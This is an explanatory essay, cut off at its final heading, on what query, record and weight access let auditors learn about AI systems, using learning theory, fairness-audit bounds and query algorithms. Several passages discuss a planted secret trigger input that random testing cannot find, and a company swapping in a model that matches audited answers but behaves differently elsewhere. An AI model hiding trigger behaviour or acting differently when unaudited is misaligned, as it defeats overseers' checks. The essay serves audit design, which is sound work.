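# What query access and weight access let an auditor of AI systems establish: an account from query learning theory

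## What an auditor wants to know and what access supplies

An AI audit is a systematic evaluation of an AI system against criteria set beforehand. A city may require one to find out whether a hiring tool favours men; a government may want one before a company releases a model that could help with cyberattacks. What an auditor can establish depends heavily on what the company lets the auditor see. Auditors ask for more access, and companies resist because they worry about trade secrets, privacy and leaks.

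*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) started the current debate. It argued that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss problems that an auditor with access to the model's internals can find. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) asked for less access. It argued that every auditor should at least be able to query the system, but that access to the whole development pipeline is often unnecessary. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026) still described the dispute as unresolved.

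Computational learning theory, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how much information and computing time it takes to identify an unknown function. Since the 1980s, researchers have proved what a learner can and cannot work out from random examples or from answers to questions the learner chooses. An auditor examining an AI system is a learner of this sort, and the theorems apply to every auditor, however skilled. However, some of the assumptions behind the theorems fit modern language models badly.

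### The audited model as a function

The theory treats the audited model as a function f, which takes an input x and returns an output f(x). For a hiring tool, x is an application and f(x) is a score. For a chatbot, x is the conversation so far and f(x) is the reply.

The running example is a small filter that stands in front of a larger system and takes in 40 yes/no features of each request, such as whether it contains computer code or names a real person. That makes 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, about 1.1 trillion. The filter behaves safely on all of them except one secret combination of the 40 answers, where it fails. The failure might be a bug, or someone might have planted it. An input is called a trigger if the model behaves differently on it than it does on almost all others. We define f(x) as 1 if the filter behaves safely on input x and 0 if it fails.

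The auditor does not know the combination, or whether there is one, and so must consider 2⁴⁰ + 1 possible filters: one with no flaw, and one for each place the flaw could be. This set is the auditor's hypothesis class, the set of functions to which the auditor assumes f belongs. A different auditor might assume that f is a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each feature and answers "yes" when the total passes a threshold. A guarantee that relies on such an assumption gives no assurance if f is outside the class.

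Each answer rules out the candidates that disagree with it, and those that remain make up the version space. Suppose, for a simpler case, that a filter's verdict repeats one of its 40 features and the auditor does not know which. The version space starts with 40 functions. The auditor sends an input with "yes" for the first 20 features and "no" for the rest, and either answer leaves 20 candidates. Six queries that each split the remaining candidates as evenly as possible always leave exactly one.

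The query complexity of the problem is then six. Bshouty (2017), in *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries*, defines query complexity as the fewest queries with which a learner of unlimited computing power can succeed. Computational complexity is the computing time needed to reach the goal with the information already in hand. In a Sudoku, for example, the printed digits determine the whole grid, so the solver needs no more information but may still need an hour to finish. *Quantum versus Classical Learnability* calls a class "exact learnable" when a polynomial number of queries is enough, and "efficiently exact learnable" only when the computation also finishes in polynomial time. (A polynomial quantity grows like a fixed power of the input length, such as 40² = 1,600 for an input of length 40, while an exponential one grows like 2⁴⁰.) The distinction matters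 for audits because an auditor who holds the full weights needs no queries, so any remaining difficulty is computational.

An auditor would often accept a description that is nearly right. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning makes this precise. The learner receives inputs drawn at random from some distribution D, each with its output. It must produce a description h that, with probability at least 1 − δ, disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D. For example, if ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the learner must have at least a 95% chance of producing a description that matches f on at least 99% of those inputs.

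The number of examples this takes depends on the richness of the hypothesis class. The standard measure of richness is the VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers on 40 numerical features have VC dimension 41. The class of filters with at most one secret combination has VC dimension 1, because any single input can be safe or failing, but no filter in the class fails on two inputs, so no pair can receive all four labellings.

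By this measure the filter could hardly be simpler, and PAC learning it is trivial. If D makes every input equally likely, the description "always safe" is wrong on one input in 1.1 trillion, but it is useless to an auditor looking for the trigger. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much learnability depends on the success criterion. Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper is usually credited with introducing PAC learning, but it set a stricter task. Valiant's learner sees only positive examples, may query inputs it chooses, and must never label a negative input positive. If "positive" means "safe", the auditor must never vouch for an input that fails. Hanneke and colleagues show that, under this rule, the class of filters with at most one bad input is not learnable from any polynomial number of examples and queries.

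### Six audit goals

Whether an auditor can learn the model depends on what the auditor wants to learn it for. Six goals cover most of what people want from an audit.

1. Estimate an average, such as an error rate or a gap between groups. Goyal and colleagues, for example, take the absolute difference between a classifier's average prediction for one group and its average for another. The result is a number with a margin of error, and it always refers to some particular population of inputs.
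2. Find a failing input. One is enough, and anyone can confirm it by running the model on it. For the filter, this means finding the secret combination.
3. Certify that no failing input exists. Bshouty lists this among the standard problems as the "zero test": decide, from queries alone, whether an unknown function equals 0 everywhere. Let 0 stand for "no failure" and the two problems are the same.
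4. Describe the whole model, which means producing an h that agrees with f on every input. Learning theorists speak of exact learning, and PAC learning is its approximate relative.
5. Learn why the model behaves as it does: which features it relies on, what it represents internally, or what its developers rewarded.
6. Confirm that the model the auditor tested is the one the company has deployed.

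Finding a failure and certifying that there is none answer the same yes/no question, but they need very different evidence. One failing input proves that a failure exists, while a list of tests without one proves little. More generally, Casper and colleagues state that a finite number of queries can never yield a guarantee about a black box unless the auditor adds assumptions. In learning theory, the added assumption is called the hypothesis class. For example, if the auditor knows that a filter merely repeats one of its 40 features, six queries settle its behaviour on all 1.1 trillion inputs. If the auditor knows only that the filter has at most one secret flaw, six safe answers settle its behaviour on only the six inputs tested.

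The question of why differs from the others because the function view leaves out how a model computes its outputs. A lookup table and a short formula can return identical outputs on every input, in which case no query can distinguish them. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of pandering to the user. By querying, an auditor can collect conversations in which the model does not adjust its answers to a user's politics. An auditor with access to the internals can try to predict the user's politics from the model's internal representations, using a classifier. If no classifier succeeds, that is stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way, since it does not seem to represent the information it would need.

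An auditor needs to confirm that a system is still the one that was examined, because AI companies change their systems constantly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate finding may mislead within days or weeks. Formally, the task is to test whether two black boxes from the same class compute the same function. Bshouty notes a simple method, which is to take any procedure that would learn one of them exactly and put each of its queries to both. If the answers ever differ, the boxes compute different functions. If they never differ, both boxes compute the only function in the class that fits the answers. The test needs at most twice as many queries as learning a single model, a bound that is useful only where exact learning is feasible.

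### Kinds of access and their counterparts

Casper and colleagues sort access into four kinds, partly using terms from software testing. Black-box access lets the auditor design inputs and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the system's internals, such as a language model's next-word probabilities or some activations (the numbers a network's internal units produce as it processes an input). White-box access is full access: the weights, all activations, the gradients that show how outputs would shift under small changes, and the ability to train the model further. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about the system's development and deployment, such as source code, training data, documentation and the company's own test results. The scheme has no separate category for records of past decisions, which many bias audits use.

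| What the auditor holds | Usual name | Nearest counterpart in learning theory |
|---|---|---|
| Records of past decisions | none | Random examples: pairs of x and f(x), with x from some distribution |
| Use of the system through an interface (API) | Black-box | Membership queries: the learner picks x and receives f(x) |
| Scores, probabilities, some activations | Grey-box | Queries with richer answers |
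| Weights | White-box | A full representation of f |
| Training data, code, documentation | Outside-the-box | None |

The term "membership query" comes from Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), in which a learner tries to identify an unknown set by asking whether a given element belongs to it. Angluin also defined stronger questions, including the equivalence query, in which the learner submits a complete description of the set and either is told that the description is correct or receives an input on which it is wrong.

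Levels of access to the model itself can be ranked by how much they reveal. As Cen and Alur observe, whoever has the weights can compute the probabilities, and whoever has the probabilities has at least the information in the plain outputs. Goyal and colleagues divide the levels more finely, from the output to the raw scores to the last hidden layer, and then back through the earlier layers one at a time. An impossibility proof for one level therefore also holds for every level below it, but not necessarily for those above.

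Papers define these access terms differently. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) keeps the 2024 division into black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses black-, grey- and white-box for access to the model, and treats information about the model and time to examine it as two further dimensions. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), however, "grey-box" means access to logs, prompts and records of tool use but not to the model's internals, and "white-box" includes the training data. An audit report that says only "grey-box" could therefore mean either partial access to the model or access to its records. The 2024 definitions work best for a comparison with learning theory because they separate the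 function f from how it came about.

### Where the match is loose

A membership query returns the value of f(x), but a language model usually picks its words at random from a distribution, so the same prompt can produce different replies, and each query returns only one of them. If a model gives a harmful reply to some prompt once in a thousand tries on average, an auditor who sends that exact prompt a thousand times has about a 37 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never seeing one. Defining f(x) as the whole distribution of replies gives each prompt a single value again, but one query no longer reveals that value.

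A language model's reply also depends on everything earlier in the conversation and, for an agent, on the files and web pages it has opened. An auditor can treat this entire history as the input, but the set of possible inputs is then enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten pieces, and real prompts can be much longer. Parts of learning theory handle infinite sets of inputs well if the hypothesis class is restricted enough. But nobody knows of a class that is restricted enough to help and certain to contain a large language model.

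It is also not always clear what f is. An outsider who queries a commercial chatbot observes the combined behaviour of the model and any input and output filters the company has added, and cannot study the parts separately. That combined function is the right one for auditing the product, but not for auditing what the model could do if somebody removed the filters.

Training documents have no counterpart among the queries. They describe how f was produced, but Cen and Alur stress that this does not determine f, because the same data or training procedure can lead to many models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. The part of this material that comes closest to a formal role is what Cen and Alur call the model skeleton, the architecture without its weights. In learning theory, a skeleton is a hypothesis class, though a vast one for a modern network. Documents are more useful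 for explaining why a system behaves as it does. Around 2017, one of the objectives behind Facebook's News Feed gave five times as much weight to emoji reactions as to likes, and the company's own data scientists later found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had read that objective would have had good reason to look for the effect, but would still have needed access to the feed to measure it.

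Past records are equivalent to random examples only if they are a fair sample of the population the auditor cares about. Records used under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, can fail this condition. The law's rules call for historical data by default and forbid auditors to infer a missing race or sex, so applicants who didn't report one are left out of the corresponding comparison. An auditor may also omit whole periods, as long as the published summary discloses it.

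## Auditing from random samples

Suppose each of the auditor's records is an independent random draw from the population the auditor cares about. The auditor can then estimate an average over that population, even though they still can't choose the inputs and may know nothing about how the model works. The number of records needed does not depend on the model.

### Estimating an average

The standard tool is Hoeffding's inequality, named after the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. An auditor draws m records, each with a value between 0 and 1, and averages them. The probability that the result is off from the true average by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2mt²). To push that probability down to δ, it is enough to have

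m = ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

Say a city wants to know what share of female applicants a hiring tool approves, to within 0.02 and with 95% confidence. Then t = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, and the formula gives about 4,600 records of female applicants. The formula does not depend on the tool, which could be a short checklist or a network with a trillion weights, so the auditor needs no hypothesis class. The tool may even decide partly at random, because each record is then one draw of an applicant and a decision together. For the same reason, the auditor can estimate a chatbot's share of harmful replies, averaged over random prompts and random replies.

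Increasing precision takes many more records than increasing confidence. Estimating the approval rate to within 0.01 takes four times as many records, about 18,400, while going from 95% to 99% confidence at the original precision takes only 6,600. The auditor also needs a full sample from each group being estimated separately. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, the auditor has to collect about 230,000 applications to get 4,600 from that group. Deeper access to the model would not help much here. In experiments on small classifiers, Goyal and colleagues found that data and computing power mattered more than model access for estimating a fairness gap.

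### Seeing a rare failure

Let e be the probability that a random input makes the model fail. The chance that m independent draws all miss the failure is (1 − e)^m, which is at most exp(−em). If the auditor will accept a probability h of missing it, then

m = ln(1/h) / e

draws are enough, and for small e the auditor can't do with noticeably fewer. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works this out for a failure that occurs once in 1,000 inputs. On average the first failure turns up after 1,000 draws, but a 95% chance of seeing one takes 2,996 draws and a 99% chance takes 4,606. Since ln(1/0.05) is almost exactly 3, a handy rule for 95% is three divided by the failure rate.

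For the filter with one secret combination among 2⁴⁰ inputs, the rule gives 3.3 trillion random draws. That is three times the number of possible inputs, so trying every input once would take fewer tests.

The same formula also gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. If 300,000 random draws produce no failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100,000. This means that if the true rate were higher, a run of 300,000 draws without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. The result is useful, but it does not show that no failing input exists. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a system that handles 10 million requests a day would fail about 100 times a day. The bound also holds only for the distribution the auditor sampled.

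### Many groups at once

The audits so far estimate a single number, but a discrimination audit often has to compare many groups, and checking only the groups defined by one attribute can miss discrimination. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a classifier that approves exactly the Black men and the white women. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it approves half of each race and half of each gender. Auditing race and gender separately would therefore reveal no disparity, even though the classifier rejects every Black woman.

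Courts have faced this problem too. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) discusses *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five Black women sued over the company's seniority system. The court did not let them sue specifically on behalf of Black women, and the judge worried that protected classes would proliferate.

With 10 yes/no attributes, a group can require "yes", require "no" or ignore each attribute, which makes 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 groups. With 40 attributes there are about 10¹⁹. The auditor can use the same records for all of them to estimate, for each group, what share of all applicants both belong to it and get approved. To have 95% confidence in K such estimates together, it is enough to allow each one a 0.05/K chance of being wrong. The number of records required by Hoeffding's formula then depends on K only through its logarithm,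 so it grows linearly with the number of attributes, even though the number of groups grows exponentially. For a margin of 0.02, 10 attributes take about 18,300 records and 40 attributes about 60,000.

Some families of groups are infinite. An auditor might want to consider every group that a linear classifier can pick out from, say, age, income and years of residence. This is where the VC dimension comes in. If a family has VC dimension v, it can split m records in at most roughly m^v different ways, however many groups it contains. So the auditor can treat it as a finite family of about m^v groups, with logarithm v·ln m. Leaving out constants, the error for all groups at once is then at most about

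√((v·ln m + ln(1/δ)) / m).

Such results, which hold for every member of a family at once, are called uniform convergence results. Kearns and colleagues prove a version that also covers a whole class of classifiers, but for an audit of one fixed model, only the richness of the groups matters. Linear groups over 18 attributes have a modest VC dimension of 19.

There has to be some limit on the family, though. "Everyone the tool misjudged" is also a group, and every imperfect tool treats that group badly. Very small groups are also a problem, because the sample contains too few of their members. To handle small groups, Kearns and colleagues multiply the gap between a group's approval rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population. A gap of 20 percentage points for a tenth of the population scores 0.02. This weighting makes the scores possible to estimate from a sample, but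 a group that makes up 1% of the population can never score above 0.01, even if the tool rejects all of its members. An auditor should mention this limitation in the report.

Auditors can compute a confidence bound for each group. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) uses the bootstrap, which redraws many samples from the auditor's sample, to compute lower bounds on the disparity that hold for all groups at once. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it becomes exact only as the sample grows. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows how the ordinary bootstrap can fail in small intersectional groups. Many redrawn samples contain no approvals from the group, and the resulting intervals are off-centre and too narrow. The paper uses a Bayesian method instead when any count is in single digits.

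### Finding the group that is treated worst

With 60,000 records and 40 attributes, then, the data are enough to expose any group with a large score. But the auditor still has to find that group, and checking every group at a billion per second would take nearly 400 years.

Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no shortcut always works. They define an auditing algorithm as one that receives people's protected attributes, their true outcomes and the model's decisions. It does not need the other features the model uses, which may be proprietary. Whenever some group has a score above γ, the algorithm must, with high probability and in polynomial time, find a group with a score above some smaller γ′. They show that this task is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning. Agnostic learning does not assume that any rule in the learner's class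 fits the data well. In the weak version, the learner only has to do slightly better than a coin flip whenever some rule in the class beats a coin flip by more.

The equivalence holds because membership in an unfairly treated group helps predict the model's decisions. Suppose a tool approves 50% of applicants overall but 80% of a group that makes up a fifth of them, for a score of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The tool must then approve 42.5% of everyone else, so guessing "approved" for members of the group and "rejected" for the rest is right 62% of the time. Conversely, if a simple rule on the protected attributes predicts the decisions better than chance, then either the people it picks out or the people it leaves out form a group with a noticeable score. So an auditor who can find such a group can learn such a rule, and vice versa.

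Agnostic learning is hard in the worst case even for simple rules, such as linear thresholds and "and" combinations of yes/no attributes. Auditing groups defined by these rules is therefore hard too. The distinction between query complexity and computational complexity also applies here, with records in place of queries. The data contain the answer, but no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find it, even with more records.

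The proof shows that hard cases exist, but a real hiring tool may not be one of them. People use machine learning every day on problems that are hard in the worst case, and because auditing is equivalent to learning, whatever works for learning can work for auditing. Kearns and colleagues tried this with linear regression on data about 1,994 US communities, looking for groups treated unfairly among all those definable by a linear threshold on 18 mostly race-related attributes. They used the auditor while training a model to predict high-crime communities, correcting the model for each such group the auditor found. The resulting models ranged from an error of 12% with an unfairness score of 0.025 to an error of 21% with no unfairness that the auditor could detect.

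Kearns, Neel and colleagues repeated this on four datasets in a follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018). Training settled on two of them, including the communities data, but less well on the other two. On one of those, a set of income records, it was still oscillating after about 180,000 rounds. They also audited models trained with other methods to be fair on each attribute separately. On three of the four datasets, these models were considerably less fair to subgroups than the ones trained against the auditor.

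Any unfair group the regression auditor finds is real, but if it finds none, it may just have searched badly, as the researchers acknowledge. To check, they cut the protected attributes down to two and compared 400 groups by brute force. After about 1,300 rounds of training, the worst score among these groups had fallen from 0.028 to below 0.0028. This is reassuring for two attributes but is weaker evidence about 18, where the search is much harder and a brute-force check of this kind is infeasible.

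Later work has looked for cases where an auditor can have a guarantee. Hsu and colleagues assume that the attributes follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. For linear groups whose boundary passes through the centre of the data, so that each contains half the population, they give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for any fixed margin of error. The auditor can test the data for the properties that such algorithms rely on instead of assuming them.

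However, Hsu and colleagues show that the problem is hard even for Gaussian data if the groups can be any size, assuming that Learning With Errors, a problem used in cryptography, is hard. In their construction, the model approves and rejects people in thin alternating stripes at right angles to a secret direction. An auditor who knew the direction could easily name an unfairly treated group. To an auditor who doesn't know it, the decisions look like coin flips, and even deciding whether such a group exists is intractable. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends the hardness result to groups that contain half the population. This is consistent with the earlier algorithm because the new result concerns a margin of error that shrinks as the number of attributes grows, so a rough audit of these groups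 is feasible but a very precise one is not.

*Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) takes a more practical approach. It uses a mixed-integer optimiser to search the "and" combinations, and tests this on 10 real datasets. The optimiser is a general-purpose solver that can often rule out large numbers of groups without listing them. If it returns a group, anyone can confirm the disparity by counting. A report that no such group exists is harder to trust because, as Hsu and colleagues had already warned, solvers of this kind get some of their speed from numerical shortcuts and heuristics that can make them wrongly report that no group exists.

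### When audit inputs differ from real ones

Every guarantee above assumes that the audit inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will meet in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow, and a customer who lives where it snows all winter. Let ε be the share of snowy drives in the test data and δ (no longer an error probability) the share in the customer's life, and let L be the difference in average loss between a car that fails in snow and one that copes. Suppose the two cars behave identically in all other weather. Srivastava proves that any method of estimating the customer's risk from m random test drives has an expected error, for at least one of the two cars, of at least

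(δL/4) · (1 − ε)^m.

Suppose an auditor records 10,000 test drives under conditions where it snows, on average, on one drive in 100,000, but the customer drives in snow half the time. If two cars differ only in that one always fails in snow and the other never does, L is 1, and their true failure rates for this customer differ by 50 percentage points. But there is a 90% chance that the test includes no snow, in which case the two cars produce the same records. The formula gives an expected error of at least 11 percentage points, whatever statistical method the auditor uses. Giving extra weight to the snowy drives would help only if the sample contained enough of them and the auditor had thought of snow.

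## Auditing with chosen queries

An auditor who chooses the inputs can test the car's software on a thousand snowy scenes without waiting for snow, as long as they think to test for it. They can also base each query on the answers to earlier ones, which lets them concentrate on the inputs they are still unsure about. The number of queries this saves varies a great deal with the hypothesis class and the audit goal, and in some cases it saves none.

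### Changing one feature at a time

A lending tool might read 40 yes/no features and approve an applicant only if certain features have certain values, such as "employed: yes" and "past default: no". Learning theorists call such a rule a conjunction. It has the same form as the "and" combinations that define groups of applicants, so there are 3⁴⁰ possible rules, because each feature can be required to be yes, required to be no, or ignored.

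To find the rule, the auditor takes one approved application, changes a single feature and submits it again. If the tool now rejects it, the rule requires the original value. If the tool still approves it, the rule ignores that feature. After 40 queries, one for each feature, the auditor knows the whole rule and can predict the decision on all 1.1 trillion possible applications. Angluin extends this method to tools that approve anyone who satisfies at least one of several conjunctions, where every condition requires a "yes". Finding each conjunction takes one approved applicant whom the conjunctions found so far don't cover, plus at most one query per feature.

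An auditor who relies on random records instead of chosen queries needs more of them and gets a weaker result. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the standard bound for a class H with |H| members. Any rule in the class that fits (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε random records is probably approximately correct, meaning that its error rate is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For 99% accuracy with 95% confidence, the bound is about 4,700 records, and the rule may still misjudge one applicant in 100.

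The auditor needs an approved application to start from, however. If the rule fixes all 40 features, the tool approves only one of 1.1 trillion possible applications, and Angluin proves that finding it can take 2ⁿ − 1 queries, where n is the number of features. Past records can supply an approved application, so a few records combined with the right to query can be far more useful than either alone.

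An auditor can also change one detail of an application and compare the tool's decisions. If two applications differ only in the applicant's sex and the tool approves one and rejects the other, its decisions depend on sex. Past records rarely contain such a pair.

Now suppose the tool reads 1,000 features but uses only 10 of them, and its decisions can depend on those 10 in any way. About 77,000 records contain enough information to predict its decisions with 99% accuracy. But a brute-force search would have to consider about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten features, and as of November 2025, Servedio knew of no faster algorithm for arbitrary distributions.

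An auditor who can query the tool can find a relevant feature quickly. They take two inputs with different verdicts and build a third, which copies one input on half of the features where the two differ and the other input on the rest. The third input's verdict must differ from that of one of the original two, and it differs from that input in only half as many features. After about ten rounds, the auditor has two inputs that differ in a single feature and get different verdicts, so the tool must use that feature. Queries mainly save computing time here. Servedio notes that algorithms of this kind take time polynomial in n and 2ᵏ, where k is the number of relevant features, and 2ᵏ is only 1,024 when k is 10.

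### Decision trees

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes/no questions in which every path ends in a verdict, called a leaf. The best known algorithms for learning a tree with s leaves from random examples alone take time n^O(log s), which grows faster than any polynomial. In 1992 Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour proposed a polynomial-time algorithm that uses membership queries and assumes that all inputs are equally likely. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz explain how it works in *Kushilevitz-Mansour algorithm for learning decision trees* (2010), as do Trevisan and Etesami in *Notes for Lecture 9* (2005).

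The algorithm describes the tree in terms of parity functions. A parity function picks out a set of features and outputs +1 if an even number of them are "yes" and −1 otherwise. If the tree's verdicts are also +1 and −1, its Fourier coefficient for a parity function is the average, over all inputs, of the product of the two outputs. A coefficient near 1 or −1 means the parity function predicts the tree well, and one near 0 means it predicts the tree about as well as guessing. The sum of all 2ⁿ parity functions, each multiplied by its coefficient, equals the tree's verdict on every input.

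For a tree with m leaves, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to at most m, so only a few can be large. Suppose m is 16 and the auditor will accept an error of ε = 0.1. The auditor can then ignore every coefficient smaller than τ = ε/(2m), or about 0.003. Ignoring them adds at most τm = 0.05 to the error, which leaves 0.05 for estimation error. With 40 features there are 1.1 trillion coefficients, and at most m/τ = 5,120 of them are large enough to keep.

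The auditor needs queries to find them. A search method from the cryptographers Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin sorts the parity functions into groups by which of the first few features they include. The auditor can estimate the sum of the squared coefficients in a group by querying pairs of inputs that match on all the later features but have independently chosen values on the first few. A random sample would almost never contain such pairs. The auditor drops any group whose sum is too small to contain a large coefficient, splits the remaining groups by the next feature, and repeats. The squared coefficients add up to 1, so only about 1/τ², or 100,000, groups can remain after any round.

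At the end, each group contains a single parity function, and the auditor estimates its coefficient from a random sample. The final description is a weighted vote of the parity functions. It predicts the tree's verdicts well, but it isn't a tree, and the auditor can learn little from it about why the tool decides as it does.

Assuming that all inputs are equally likely is a serious weakness, because most combinations of 40 answers describe nobody. A description that is right on 90% of combinations could be wrong about every real applicant. Servedio describes later algorithms, beginning with one by Nader Bshouty in 1995, that remove this assumption by combining queries with random examples from whatever distribution matters. An auditor who has both records and query access can therefore learn a tree of moderate size that is accurate for the actual applicants. Irrelevant features add little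 to the number of queries needed. *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon, 2019) studies algorithms that learn trees of depth d using a number of queries that grows exponentially with d but only logarithmically with the number of features.

Queries also help when the tool approves anyone who satisfies at least one of k conjunctions. Such a rule is called a DNF formula (for disjunctive normal form). An algorithm by Valiant that needs no membership queries takes time of order nᵏ. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Steven Rudich used queries to reduce this to a polynomial in n and 2ᵏ, and *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (2025) presents an even faster algorithm.

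Most of these comparisons are between the best known algorithms, so someone may still find a fast one that needs only records. But queries provably help for some classes if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning* (Feldman, 2009) describes the usual construction. It starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone who doesn't have its secret key, then reserves a small, known block of inputs on which the outputs give the key. Random examples almost never fall in the block, but an auditor with queries can query those inputs and read the key.

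### Estimating a fairness gap

An auditor who only wants an average may not need to learn the whole model. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) ask how many queries an auditor needs to estimate demographic parity (the difference between two groups' approval rates) to within ε. They assume the auditor knows the hypothesis class H and the distribution of applicants but can learn the tool's decisions only by querying it.

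Random sampling takes on the order of 1/ε² queries, but for simple classes, chosen queries can take far fewer. Suppose the tool approves everyone above some credit score, and the auditor wants one group's approval rate to within 1 percentage point. The auditor queries the group's median score, and the answer shows which half of the group contains the cut-off. Six queries, each halving the remaining range, narrow the cut-off to a band containing less than 2% of the group, so using the middle of the band as the cut-off gives the approval rate to within 1 point. A random sample would take about 18,400 queries for 95% confidence.

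The same idea works in higher dimensions. In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. For linear classifiers on d features whose boundary passes through the centre of the data, this takes on the order of d·log(1/ε) queries under certain well-behaved distributions. With 20 features and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, active learning takes about 130 queries, compared with 10,000 for sampling. Once the auditor has a description that is wrong on a small enough share of applicants, the auditor can calculate the gap from it.

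Even this may be more than the auditor needs, because two quite different classifiers can have the same gap. Yan and Zhang therefore define the number of queries still required when the version space is V:

- Cost(V) = 0 if no two classifiers in V have gaps that differ by more than 2ε.
- Otherwise, Cost(V) = 1 + min over x of max over y of Cost(V[x, y]), where V[x, y] contains the members of V that give answer y on input x.

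The audit can be described as a game in which the auditor picks the query x that leaves the least work to do, assuming an opponent will pick the least helpful answer y that some classifier in V could still give. When the game ends, the auditor reports the midpoint between the smallest and largest gaps among the classifiers left in V, which is within ε of the truth.

Suppose a tool ranks eight equally common applicants in one group by score, approves those at or above an unknown cut-off, and rejects everyone in the other group. The gap is then the share of the eight that the tool approves. There are nine possible cut-offs, including one that rejects everyone. One well-chosen query leaves at most five of them, and a second leaves at most three. The gaps for three neighbouring cut-offs differ by at most 2/8, so the middle gap is within 1/8 of the true one. If ε is 1/8, the audit can stop after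 these two queries, whereas identifying the exact cut-off could take four.

Yan and Zhang prove that this strategy never needs more than Cost(H) queries and that no deterministic strategy can guarantee success with fewer. It uses at most about ln|H| times as many queries as random sampling. However, working out which query to send is computationally hard. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate Cost(H) to within a factor of 0.3·ln|H|.

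They therefore offer a more practical randomised algorithm. A learning procedure proposes a candidate classifier, and the auditor looks for a small set of queries that would determine the gap if the company's tool gave the same answers as the candidate. If the tool's answers match the candidate's, the audit ends. If one differs, the learning procedure uses it to propose a better candidate. The number of queries exceeds Cost(H) by only logarithmic factors. Each step still requires finding a classifier in the class that best fits given data, which is slow for some classes.

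### When the company changes its model after the audit

An accurate estimate can become useless if the company replaces its model after the audit. The company has seen the queries, so it can choose a new model that gives the same answers to them but behaves differently elsewhere. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate is within ε of the true value for every model in the class that agrees with the recorded answers. The game strategy has this property because it stops only when all the remaining classifiers have nearly the same gap.

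Random sampling doesn't guarantee that a later model that agrees with the audit record will have a similar gap. Suppose one group has 20,000 members, the hypothesis class can label them in any way, and the tool always rejects the other group. The auditor queries 10,000 members of the first group at random, about the number needed for ε = 0.01. The tool rejects all of them, and the auditor correctly reports no gap. The company then switches to a model that approves the 10,000 members the auditor didn't query. The new model agrees with every answer in the audit record, but the gap is now 50 percentage points.

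Protection against this can require a very large number of queries. In a similar example with n people and ε = 1/4, a constant number of random queries gives a good estimate however large n is, but a manipulation-proof estimate requires queries on more than half of the people. When the class allows any labelling, an answer about one person gives no information about another, so the auditor must check most people individually. In a restricted class such as the credit-score cut-offs, a few answers determine many other decisions, so protection takes few queries. The protection also covers only new models that belong to the class, and it assumes that the company answered the queries truthfully.

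If the auditor isn't worried about later changes, random choices help. In the same example, any deterministic auditor who makes at most n/2 queries can be wrong by 1/4 or more, because one model can match another on those queries and differ on everyone else. Yan and Zhang also consider linear classifiers with a boundary anywhere, where the applicants in each group follow a Gaussian distribution. Auditing these requires on the order of d or 1/ε² queries, whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. For ε = 0.05, 1/ε² is 400, so choosing queries reduces the number needed for a tool with 20 features but not for one with 1,000.

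They also prove a more general limit. If a class has a VC dimension well above 1/ε², then for some distribution and some classifier in the class, every method needs on the order of 1/ε² queries. At ε = 0.05, 1/ε² is 400, and the VC dimension of a large neural network is far above that. An auditor who wants only an average from such a model therefore has no guarantee of doing better than a random sample.

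### Outcome indistinguishability

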